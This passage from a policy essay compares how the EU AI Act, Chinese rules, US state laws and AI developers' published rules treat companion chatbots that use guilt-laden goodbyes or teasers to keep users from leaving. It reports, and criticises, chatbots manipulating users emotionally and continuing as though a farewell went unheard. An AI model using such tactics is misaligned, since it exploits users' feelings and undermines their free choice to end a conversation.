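The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher threshold. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the techniques aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm. The European Commission's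 guidelines of February 2025 separate manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its purpose and respects people's autonomy.

De Freitas and colleagues say that the farewells they studied align with the Act's account of manipulative techniques. That may be right, but it doesn't address the Act's condition of significant harm. Neither another 26 seconds with Jessie nor Ben's twenty minutes meets that condition. A companion that kept a depressed user up every night and away from his friends might well meet it. Akbulut and colleagues chose a wider definition than the Act's, partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large one across a society.

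China's rules on human-like interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, deal with AI companions much more directly. The draft that the Chinese internet regulator published in December 2025 bars providers from designing a service to replace people's social lives, control them psychologically or make them dependent. It also bans emotional manipulation that damages users' mental health, and requires an easy way to leave that the provider doesn't obstruct. A user who is reproached for saying goodbye could argue that the reproach is an obstruction. The company could answer that the user was free to close the window, but that answer is weaker when the chatbot carries on as though the user had said nothing.

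American state laws on AI companions have mostly started with disclosure and self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human and to respond to signs of suicidal thinking. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes similar duties and adds regular reminders for children to take a break. Neither law forbids chatbots from making adults feel guilty about leaving. An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement. Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, comes closest to addressing this tactic directly, since it targets chatbots that simulate distress, loneliness or guilt when a child wants to end a conversation.

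| Rule | What it mainly turns on | A guilt-inducing goodbye | A merely warm assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the method is honest and could be disclosed | Ruled out, unless the appeal is accurate and relevant | Allowed |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The assistant's aim, and its effect on reliance | Ruled out | Allowed, if it doesn't encourage reliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Aim or effect, together with significant harm | Usually outside the ban | Outside the ban |
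| China's draft rules | The aim of the design, harm, and pressure on people who want to leave | Probably ruled out | Allowed, with safeguards |
| New York and California | Concealment that it is an AI, and risk of self-harm | Not forbidden for adults | Allowed, with reminders or notices |

The teaser that kept people longest is harder to identify as manipulative than the plea. If the assistant has one more thing to say, the teaser is accurate, and it doesn't make anyone feel guilty or prevent them from leaving. OpenAI's rule against steering would cover the teaser if its purpose was to prolong the session, but to determine that, an outsider would need to know how the company trained the model.
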